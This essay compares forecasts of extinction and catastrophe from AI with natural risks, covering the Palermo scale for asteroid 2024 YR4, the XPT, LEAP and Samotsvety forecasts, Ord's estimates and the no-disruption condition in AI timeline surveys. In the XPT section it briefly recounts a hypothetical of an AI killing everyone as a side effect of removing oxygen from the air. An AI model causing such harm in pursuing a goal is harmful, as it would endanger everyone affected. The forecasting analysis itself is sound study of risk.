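Astronomers have a standard way to compare a specific threat with a long-run rate. When they find an asteroid that might hit the Earth on a certain date, they want to know whether it adds much to the danger from all the other asteroids that could hit before then. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the Palermo scale for this purpose:

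Palermo value = log10 [ impact probability / (background rate × years remaining) ]

The background rate is the average number of impacts per year with at least as much energy as the predicted one. Chesley and colleagues estimate it as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where *E* is the predicted impact's energy in megatons of TNT. Multiplying this rate by the number of years until the predicted impact gives roughly the chance that another asteroid hits with at least as much energy first.

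The scale is logarithmic, so each whole step is a factor of ten. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, NASA's guide for the public, a predicted impact with a value of 0 is as threatening as the background. At −2 it is 1% as likely as a background impact, and at +2 it is 100 times as likely.

Including the years remaining before a possible impact keeps a distant threat from looking urgent. Chesley and colleagues give the example of Eros, an asteroid that has about a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. The impact would be colossal, but its Palermo value is only −3.9 because so many other asteroids could hit the Earth in the meantime. Ord's estimate for extinction by asteroid is also one in a million, but for the next hundred years.

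The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth came much closer to zero. Astronomers spotted the asteroid in late December 2024. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that on 18 February 2025, the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger.

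To find the asteroid's Palermo value, we first need its energy. NASA estimated that it was 130 to 300 feet across, or about 40 to 90 metres. We assume a diameter of 60 metres and the density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre that Chesley and colleagues list for a standard near-Earth asteroid. Its mass is then about 290,000 tonnes. A NASA table reproduced by R&D World gives its speed relative to the Earth, before the Earth's gravity accelerates it, as 13.26 km per second. Gravity would raise that to about 17.3 km per second at impact. The energy, half the mass times the speed squared, is about 10.5 megatons.

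The formula for the background rate gives 0.0046 impacts a year, or one about every 220 years. The chance of a background impact in the 7.84 years left was therefore about 3.6%. Dividing the asteroid's 3.1% chance of impact by 3.6% gives 0.87, and the base-ten logarithm of 0.87 is −0.06. When its estimated risk peaked, this one asteroid was nearly as likely to hit Earth as all others of its size or larger combined over the same period.

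The answer depends on the asteroid's size, which was poorly known. If 2024 YR4 was 40 metres across, its 3.1% chance of impact was a third of the background risk, a Palermo value of about −0.5. If it was 90 metres across, the same chance was 2.3 times the background risk, a value of about +0.4, because larger impacts are rarer. The ratio has a sevenfold range even though the date was known and the probability was carefully calculated.

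The probability fell to 1.5% on 19 February and to 0.28% after observations the following night. In its closing notice of 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. For a 60-metre asteroid, that corresponds to a Palermo value of about −3, or about a thousandth of the background risk.

Astronomers expected the probability to rise before it fell. Suppose the places where the asteroid could be on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every place is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. A few more observations shorten the line again, and usually the Earth is no longer on it. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) also explained the rise as the Earth filling more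 of a shrinking region. The fall to almost zero is consistent with the earlier 3.1%, because a threat with that probability should go away about 97 times out of 100.

### What AI lacks

To do the same calculation for AI, we would need a background rate, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. We could use the rate of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.09% over 78 years. The 3% forecast is at least 33 times as high, which would be at least +1.5 on the Palermo scale. The 0.38% forecast is at least 4 times as high, which would be at least +0.6.

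Even with a borrowed background rate, though, AI forecasts have no equivalent of the asteroid's orbit. Astronomers calculated the 3.1% from measurements of the asteroid's position and the laws of gravity. Anyone with the same measurements can repeat the calculation, and ESA's figure for the same day was 2.8%. AI researchers also get new evidence all the time, but they have no agreed rule for how much a given result should change a forecast.

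An asteroid forecast is also easier to check because the possible impact has a date. We will know on 23 December 2032 whether 2024 YR4 hit Earth, and astronomers usually find out much sooner. Chesley and colleagues considered eight early cases serious enough to deserve aggressive observation. New data ruled out seven of them, and the eighth was an asteroid that astronomers had lost. No comparable observations could lower a forecast of extinction by AI in 2100 from 3% to 0.004% within a week.

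The astronomers' background rate includes asteroids that they have already found and know to be harmless for now. Chesley and colleagues considered counting only undiscovered asteroids, but that danger shrinks as surveys find more of them, so it would be a poor fixed standard for comparison. For a comparison with AI over the rest of this century, the shrinking number is more relevant because it reflects the asteroid danger we still face. Ratios based on long-run rates therefore tend to make AI look less dangerous relative to asteroids than ratios based on up-to-date surveys would.

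### Extinction and car crashes

In April 2016, *The Atlantic* reported that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill the average person. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016). The report's arithmetic was correct. Car crashes kill about one American in 9,395 each year, or roughly 0.01%. The report compared this with a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, which is more than nine times as high.

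The trouble was that the 0.1% was neither a measured rate nor a forecast. It came from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which had to decide how much weight to give to harm in the distant future. The Stern Review rejected the idea that people's welfare matters less merely because they live later, but it allowed for the chance that there will be no people left to benefit. For this purpose, it assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year.

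A risk of a tenth of a percent a year compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Over 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, it would leave humanity with a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. Few readers questioned the number, perhaps because it sounds small. An economist can reasonably use it to stop a calculation from running on forever, but using it as an estimate of the danger would require a good deal of evidence.

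Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, describes how the assumption turned into an estimate. The report's main text said the Stern Review "suggested" the 0.1%, which was true but misleading. A full-page quotation in the report called it an "estimate", and *The Atlantic* built its article around that. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published a correction that accepted the main criticism and linked to it. The project also got *The Atlantic* to change its article. The magazine's new note described the number as an economic modelling assumption, but gave it as ".01", which is ten times too high.

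*Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016), an article for *Fortune*, made another error. It converted the yearly risk of a fatal car crash to a lifetime risk of 1 in 120, but wrote this as 1.2% instead of about 0.8%. In July 2016, after the original claim had been corrected, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) was still comparing the Stern Review's 0.1% with the risk of a car crash.

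We can redo the comparison with numbers intended as forecasts. At the American rate, the risk of dying in a car crash over 78 years is about 0.83%. Extinction would kill everyone, so the XPT forecasts of extinction from AI also apply to any one person who would otherwise live through the whole period. That person is 3.6 times as likely to die from AI as in a car crash if we use the AI experts' forecast of 3%, and less than half as likely if we use the superforecasters' 0.38%.

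## What have forecasters said when asked about both kinds of risk?

The forecasts of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI come from the XPT, which also covered nuclear war and natural disasters. We can therefore compare the risks from AI and nature using forecasts from the same people, with the same definitions and deadlines. But the XPT's figures for natural disasters are also judgements, so we need to check them against the evidence from craters, ash and death counts.

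### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the XPT from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

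The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Such prizes don't work for questions about 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. For the long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer their predictions are. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question yourself.

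Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to scoring based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But if everyone in a tournament makes the same mistake about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards them for it.

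The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many people in the effective altruism movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The comments also report that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 commentary *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length.

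### AI against nature and nuclear war

The table gives the median forecasts from a summary the institute wrote with the researcher Rose Hadshar. Every row except the second shows forecasts from superforecasters.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
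| AI (AI experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

"Other natural causes" covers events such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not disease. The institute's funders worried that a long discussion of deadly pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament. Participants answered once, without debating in teams.

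Superforecasters considered AI less likely than natural causes other than disease to cause human extinction by 2030, but more likely to do so by 2050 or 2100. For 2030, they gave AI one chance in a million, a quarter of what they gave those natural causes. LeCun's asteroid remark would have fitted their view fairly well if he had meant only the years to 2030. But they considered AI 21 times as likely as those natural causes to cause extinction by 2050, and 88 times as likely by 2100.

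The 2030 ranking depends on very small probabilities that participants may not have been confident in. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 from any cause was 0.01%, about seven times the sum of their medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease. Medians don't have to add up, and the total includes pathogens and unlisted causes. Still, the remainder is far larger than the difference between the medians for AI and natural causes.

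The ranking also depends on the severity of the outcome. Superforecasters considered AI about half as likely as nuclear war, and twice as likely as a natural pathogen, to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They considered AI five times as likely as nuclear war, and about 200 times as likely as a natural pathogen, to cause extinction.

Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of how likely forecasters thought each kind of catastrophe was to end in extinction. The figure was about 18% for AI, compared with 9% for natural causes other than pathogens, 2% for nuclear war and 0.2% for natural pathogens. Someone on a remote island would probably survive a nuclear war or a plague. Some teams argued that people would survive an AI catastrophe too, since two million people live in the Sahara and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied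 that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they wouldn't have to face the embarrassment of being wrong about 2100. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

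The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find the questions that divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

One way to choose between the groups is to favour the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave it 0.24%. Hadshar advises caution, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other. Even 0.088% is 20 times the superforecasters' median for natural causes other than disease.

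The superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe was more likely than AI catastrophe, but they still put AI first for extra effort. When the organisers asked how to divide an additional $10,000 or 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Nuclear war came first only when superforecasters were asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where none of these dangers yet received public or private money.

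### Do the natural figures match the records?

We can check whether the forecasters expected a steady risk from asteroids and volcanoes by converting their extinction forecast for each period to an average yearly rate.

| Period | Natural causes other than disease | AI (superforecasters) | AI (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
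| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The natural rate is almost flat, as it should be. The superforecasters' rate for AI rises more than 500-fold. The AI experts' rate peaks before 2050 and then falls by almost a third, which makes sense if they think of AI as a step risk.

The forecast rate of natural extinction is also compatible with our species' long survival. It averages about 1 in 1.8 million a year over the whole period, well below the likely ceiling of 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated. We can't use that ceiling to judge whether the forecast is too low.

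The superforecasters' 0.05% forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 implies a judgement about how deadly supereruptions are. If supereruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, there is about a 0.46% chance of one by 2100. Even if they accounted for the entire 0.05%, each would have only an 11% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Across the published range of return periods, that chance ranges from 3% to 31%.

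The pandemic forecasts differed most clearly from past rates, even though pandemics have the best records of death tolls. The main tournament asked about a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of people within five years. Superforecasters gave this a 3.6% chance by 2100, and the experts gave it 8.1%. The 1918 pandemic passed that threshold, and its 400-year return period implies a 17.7% chance of another by 2100, about five times the superforecasters' figure and more than twice the experts'.

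Astral Codex Ten starts from a similar base rate, about 20% by 2100, and considers both forecasts reasonable because medicine has improved. That may well be right, but it makes the estimate of natural risk partly a forecast about medicine. Clancy calculates that the yearly risk in the superforecasters' answers falls from 0.07% before 2030 to 0.04% after 2050, but warns that most such changes are small compared with the noise in the answers. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

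Natural pandemics can rank above or below AI as a catastrophic risk, depending on whether we use the historical record or forecasts. If we extend the historical curve to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, we get one about every 3,000 years, or a 2.6% chance by 2100. That is higher than the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, whereas their own 1% for natural pathogens is lower. Nobody knows whether the curve holds for pandemics that large, so superforecasters' views on AI and natural pandemics are too close to rank with any confidence. The AI experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe is well above both pandemic estimates.

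### Toby Ord's estimates

Ord published his estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They cover the next hundred years, a slightly longer period than the XPT's, and they are for existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

| Cause | Ord, next 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
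| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2.3 |
| Any cause | 17% | 1% | 17 |

Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider it only about five times as dangerous. Ord considers nuclear war 10 times as dangerous as natural causes other than disease, and the superforecasters consider it 17 times as dangerous. Hadshar writes that both consider AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, and nuclear war about ten times as dangerous as nature, but only the second comparison is roughly right.

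For asteroids and volcanoes, which have records, their estimates are within a factor of about two, and part of that difference comes from Ord's longer period. Almost all of the difference in their totals comes from AI and engineered pathogens. But they also nearly agree on nuclear war, which has never killed a tenth of humanity, so agreement doesn't prove that there is good data.

### Samotsvety's list

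In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. They gave war 23%, a natural pandemic 22%, AI 10%, volcanoes 1% and asteroids 0.02%. By their estimates, AI is 500 times as likely as an asteroid to cause that many deaths, but less than half as likely as a natural pandemic.

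The group produced its percentages in different ways and labelled each one either "best model" or "forecaster aggregate". The asteroid figure comes from a model. An asteroid like the one that exploded over Siberia in 1908 arrives about every 300 years, and the group gave it a 0.3% chance of hitting a large enough urban area, which comes to 0.01% per decade. A 100-metre asteroid arrives about every 1,000 years, with a 3% chance of hitting such an area and a 66% chance that someone deflects it first, which adds another 0.01% per decade.

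For AI, the group averaged six opinions that ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together these give a 40% chance of a million deaths (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). All three inputs are opinions, and the result includes wars fought with AI, which also count towards the figure for war.

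The other numbers are in between. Four pandemics in the last hundred years were deadly enough to count, which implies a 33.5% chance per decade, and the forecasters lowered this to 22% after considering changes in medicine and travel. The volcano figure counts as model-based, but different methods gave estimates from 0.09% to 5% per decade, and the group settled on 0.2% to 2% as "a judgment call".

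### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

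Both groups, however, overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than they would have by assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen.

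Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. The institute now regularly surveys experts and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, it asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts' forecast for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

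AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026. If the experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, they gave such a result about a 5% chance of happening by November 2026. One surprise of that size is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even a good forecaster should see one in every twenty such forecasts. The evidence is stronger when combined with the olympiad result and the other AI tests, where the errors were all in the same direction.

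Forecasts of AI's practical skills have also been too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. When LEAP asked about this in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Yet Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost.

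### Forecasts of harm in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about catastrophes, using the XPT's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

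| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% from the XPT's AI experts in 2022. But the two groups were different, and the XPT's had closer ties to effective altruism, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The label "slow" may also be misleading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that LEAP's slowest scenario already describes something close to AGI, so someone who expects less than that has no scenario to choose.

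LEAP asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. LEAP didn't separate natural disasters from other causes, but the XPT superforecasters put the risk from natural pathogens and other natural causes together at about 1% by 2100. If we borrow that figure, an AI catastrophe is twice as likely as a natural one with slow progress and ten times as likely with rapid progress.

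Superforecasters think some kinds of harm from AI are likely. Those in LEAP gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%.

Some recent figures sound far more alarming, partly because they count less severe outcomes as catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, covers 24 kinds of AI risk and reports at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years for 18 of them. According to the researchers' announcement, *New paper*, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. It makes little sense to rank a financial loss against a supereruption that kills a tenth of humanity.

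Other estimates are high even for extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports this estimate and adds that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Ord's estimate for extinction by asteroid is equivalent to one in 10 million per decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least a million times higher. But it is one person's judgement, and people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than most.

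### What mistakes about progress imply about harm

There is a good case for a large correction to the forecasts of AI risk by 2030, although people who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger just as badly. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the XPT had chosen as the judge, would say by 2030 that AGI exists. If their one-in-a-million forecast of extinction from AI by 2030 depended entirely on AGI, they were implying a 1 in 10,000 chance that AGI, if it existed, would kill everyone by then. With that chance unchanged, raising the probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to 4% would make AI as likely as natural causes other than disease to cause extinction, and raising it to 40% would make AI ten times as likely. The forecast that AI was less likely than these natural causes to cause extinction by 2030 therefore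 depended on AI progressing slowly.

The forecasts for 2100 should change less. Astral Codex Ten points out that most participants already expected AGI by then and disagreed mainly about whether it would be disastrous. Superforecasters who were told to assume AGI by 2070 still put extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

An olympiad medal is evidence of ability, but a catastrophe also requires that an AI, or someone using one, does enormous harm and that nobody stops it. Faster progress could make the harm harder to stop. Both optimists and pessimists among LEAP's forecasters argued that it leaves society less time to adapt, and the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 was five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one. But some XPT teams expected AI to help with safety research and security, so these would also improve faster.

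The experts' better record on AI tests may not be a reason to trust their 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the experts also expected more from carbon capture and cheap green hydrogen and were further from the truth on both. Perhaps they expected all technology to move quickly and happened to be closer on AI. Across the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks.

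Waiting until 2100 may not show which forecast was better either. The AI experts gave a 97% chance that AI won't have wiped us out by then, and the superforecasters gave 99.6%. If it hasn't, that will be little reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

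## What does assuming no major disruption to science do to a probability?

In the best-known surveys of AI experts, the main question is when AI will outperform people at everything, and researchers tell respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. Respondents therefore have to leave out events that could delay AI, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a large asteroid impact. Anyone who compares their forecasts with the rate of asteroid impacts is comparing forecasts that assume no such catastrophe with the rate of one.

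How much this assumption changes a forecast depends on how likely a disruption is. Natural disasters large enough to disrupt science are so rare that ruling them out barely changes the forecast. Ruling out war, a depression or a ban on AI research could change it a lot, but it isn't clear from the wording whether all of these count as disruptions.

### Where the wording came from

In January 2011, 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence filled in an informal questionnaire, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). Sandberg and Bostrom asked them to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress" and to give the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

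Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, with 170 responses. They wanted results comparable with earlier polls, but they worded the condition differently, asking respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. This time the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040.

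The 2012 condition seems to exclude more than the 2011 one. A depression that halved research budgets for ten years could well be a major negative disruption, so the people who answered in 2012 could have ignored it. The people at the 2011 conference should have allowed for it, because it wouldn't be a global catastrophe that halts progress.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, kept the 2012 sentence in the surveys it ran with others in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but used a stricter definition of HLMI, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines 1,714 answers from the 2023 survey into a forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

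The condition applies only to the date. It begins "For the purposes of this question", and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the three questions about extinction without it. In one of them, researchers had to give the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%. That answer should allow for every future, including any in which a war destroys the AI companies in 2030. We can therefore set it beside a natural risk per century without correcting for disruption, although the outcome is broader than extinction. (AI Impacts' question about the overall effect of HLMI has a different condition, that HLMI exists.)

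The no-disruption assumption matters when somebody uses the date itself, for example by multiplying together the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and the chance that it turns out disastrously. The assumption is also easy to omit when citing the forecast. Grace and colleagues begin the relevant sentence of their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 without that condition.

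### How the condition changes the number

Let A be the arrival of HLMI by 2047, and let D be a major disruption to science before then, with probability *d*. The unconditional probability of HLMI by 2047 is

P(A) = P(A | no D) × (1 − d) + P(A | D) × d

The first product covers futures without a disruption, and the second covers futures with one. The 50% from the 2023 survey is P(A | no D). To get P(A), we also need two numbers that the survey didn't collect: the chance of a disruption, and the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 if one occurs. The table shows P(A) for three values of each.

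| Chance of disruption (*d*) | P(A) if disruption rules out HLMI by 2047 | P(A) if disruption halves the chance, to 25% | P(A) if disruption raises the chance, to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 45% | 47.5% | 51% |
| 30% | 35% | 42.5% | 53% |

The last column could apply if a war led governments to spend heavily on military research and this sped up AI. The unconditional probability would then be higher than the conditional one. But most people who worry about disruption have the first column in mind, where the correction is to multiply the conditional probability by 1 − *d*.

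Even a modest correction can move the 50% date by decades. Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis of the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the combined HLMI forecast reaches 80% only in 2110. It therefore rises 30 percentage points in the 63 years after 2047, or about half a point a year. If *d* is 10% and a disruption rules out HLMI, the conditional forecast has to reach 55.6% before the unconditional one reaches 50%. At that rate, this happens in about 2059. If *d* is 30%, it happens in about 2092, and if *d* is above 50%, it never happens. These dates are rough, because the real curve isn't a straight line and *d* should grow with time, but they show why it is safer to correct a probability than a date.

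### Which disruptions are likely enough to matter

We can estimate *d* for natural disasters from their measured rates. The survey took place in October 2023, about 24 years before the end of 2047. An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in those 24 years is about 1 in 21,000. If supereruptions happen once every 17,000 years, the chance of one is about 1 in 700. The chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is about 0.8%, if we trust the extrapolation to one every 3,000 years.

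Together these give a *d* of about 0.9%. If every one of those disasters ended AI research for decades, the 50% would fall to 49.5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the pandemic, whose rate is the least certain of the three. Asteroids and supereruptions alone would lower the 50% to 49.9%.

Human causes matter more than natural ones. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 3.85% chance that some catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and nuclear war was the largest single cause they considered. Accounting for that risk would lower the 50% to about 48%. But a disaster that killed far fewer people could also stop AI research. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

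Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate how likely such setbacks are to delay transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Assuming the technical problems could be solved in time, they put the chance of a delay beyond 2043 at 30% for regulation, 30% for war, 10% for pandemics, 10% for delay caused by AI itself and 5% for a severe depression. For example, they get the figure for depressions by assuming that a severe one happens once every 200 years, or has about a 10% chance of happening over 20 years, and that it has a 50% chance of delaying AI for long enough to matter.

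The chance of avoiding all five is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 38%, so *d* is about 62%. Multiplying the survey's 50% by that 38% gives 19%. If we count only war, pandemics and depressions, *d* is about 40% and the result is 30%. The list doesn't include asteroids or volcanoes.

These estimates are personal judgements from an essay that argues for a very low overall number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities together is almost bound to produce one. They also define the goal differently from HLMI. Someone who doesn't share their pessimism about technology could still think that war and regulation together have a 30% chance of delaying AI past 2047, which would reduce an even chance to about one in three.

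### Competing risks

Two events are competing risks if one can prevent the other by happening first. A man who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70. The share of people who die of cancer is therefore lower than it would be if nobody died of anything else. Both shares are useful, but a doctor who confused them would misjudge how many cancer deaths to expect.

HLMI and a disruption to science compete in the same way. Suppose HLMI arrives at a constant rate *a* of 2% a year, and a disruption that permanently ends AI research arrives at a constant rate *b* of 1% a year. If we remove the disruption, the chance of HLMI within 50 years is 1 − exp(−50a), or 63%. If we leave it in, the chance that HLMI comes first is

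a/(a + b) × [1 − exp(−50(a + b))]

which is 52%. In another 26% of futures the disruption comes first, and in the remaining 22% neither has happened by the end of the 50 years.

Multiplying the 63% by the 61% chance of 50 years without a disruption gives only 38%, which is too low for the unconditional probability because it omits the futures in which HLMI arrives before a disruption. There are many of these, so P(A | D) is 34%, not zero. Multiplying by 1 − *d* is therefore correct only if *d* is the chance of a disruption that comes early enough to prevent HLMI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates are roughly of this kind, but the chance of a war at any time before 2047 is not.

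That example also assumes that the two events are independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AI gets closer to replacing human workers. A country that saw a rival about to pull ahead might fear for its economy and army and attack while it still could.

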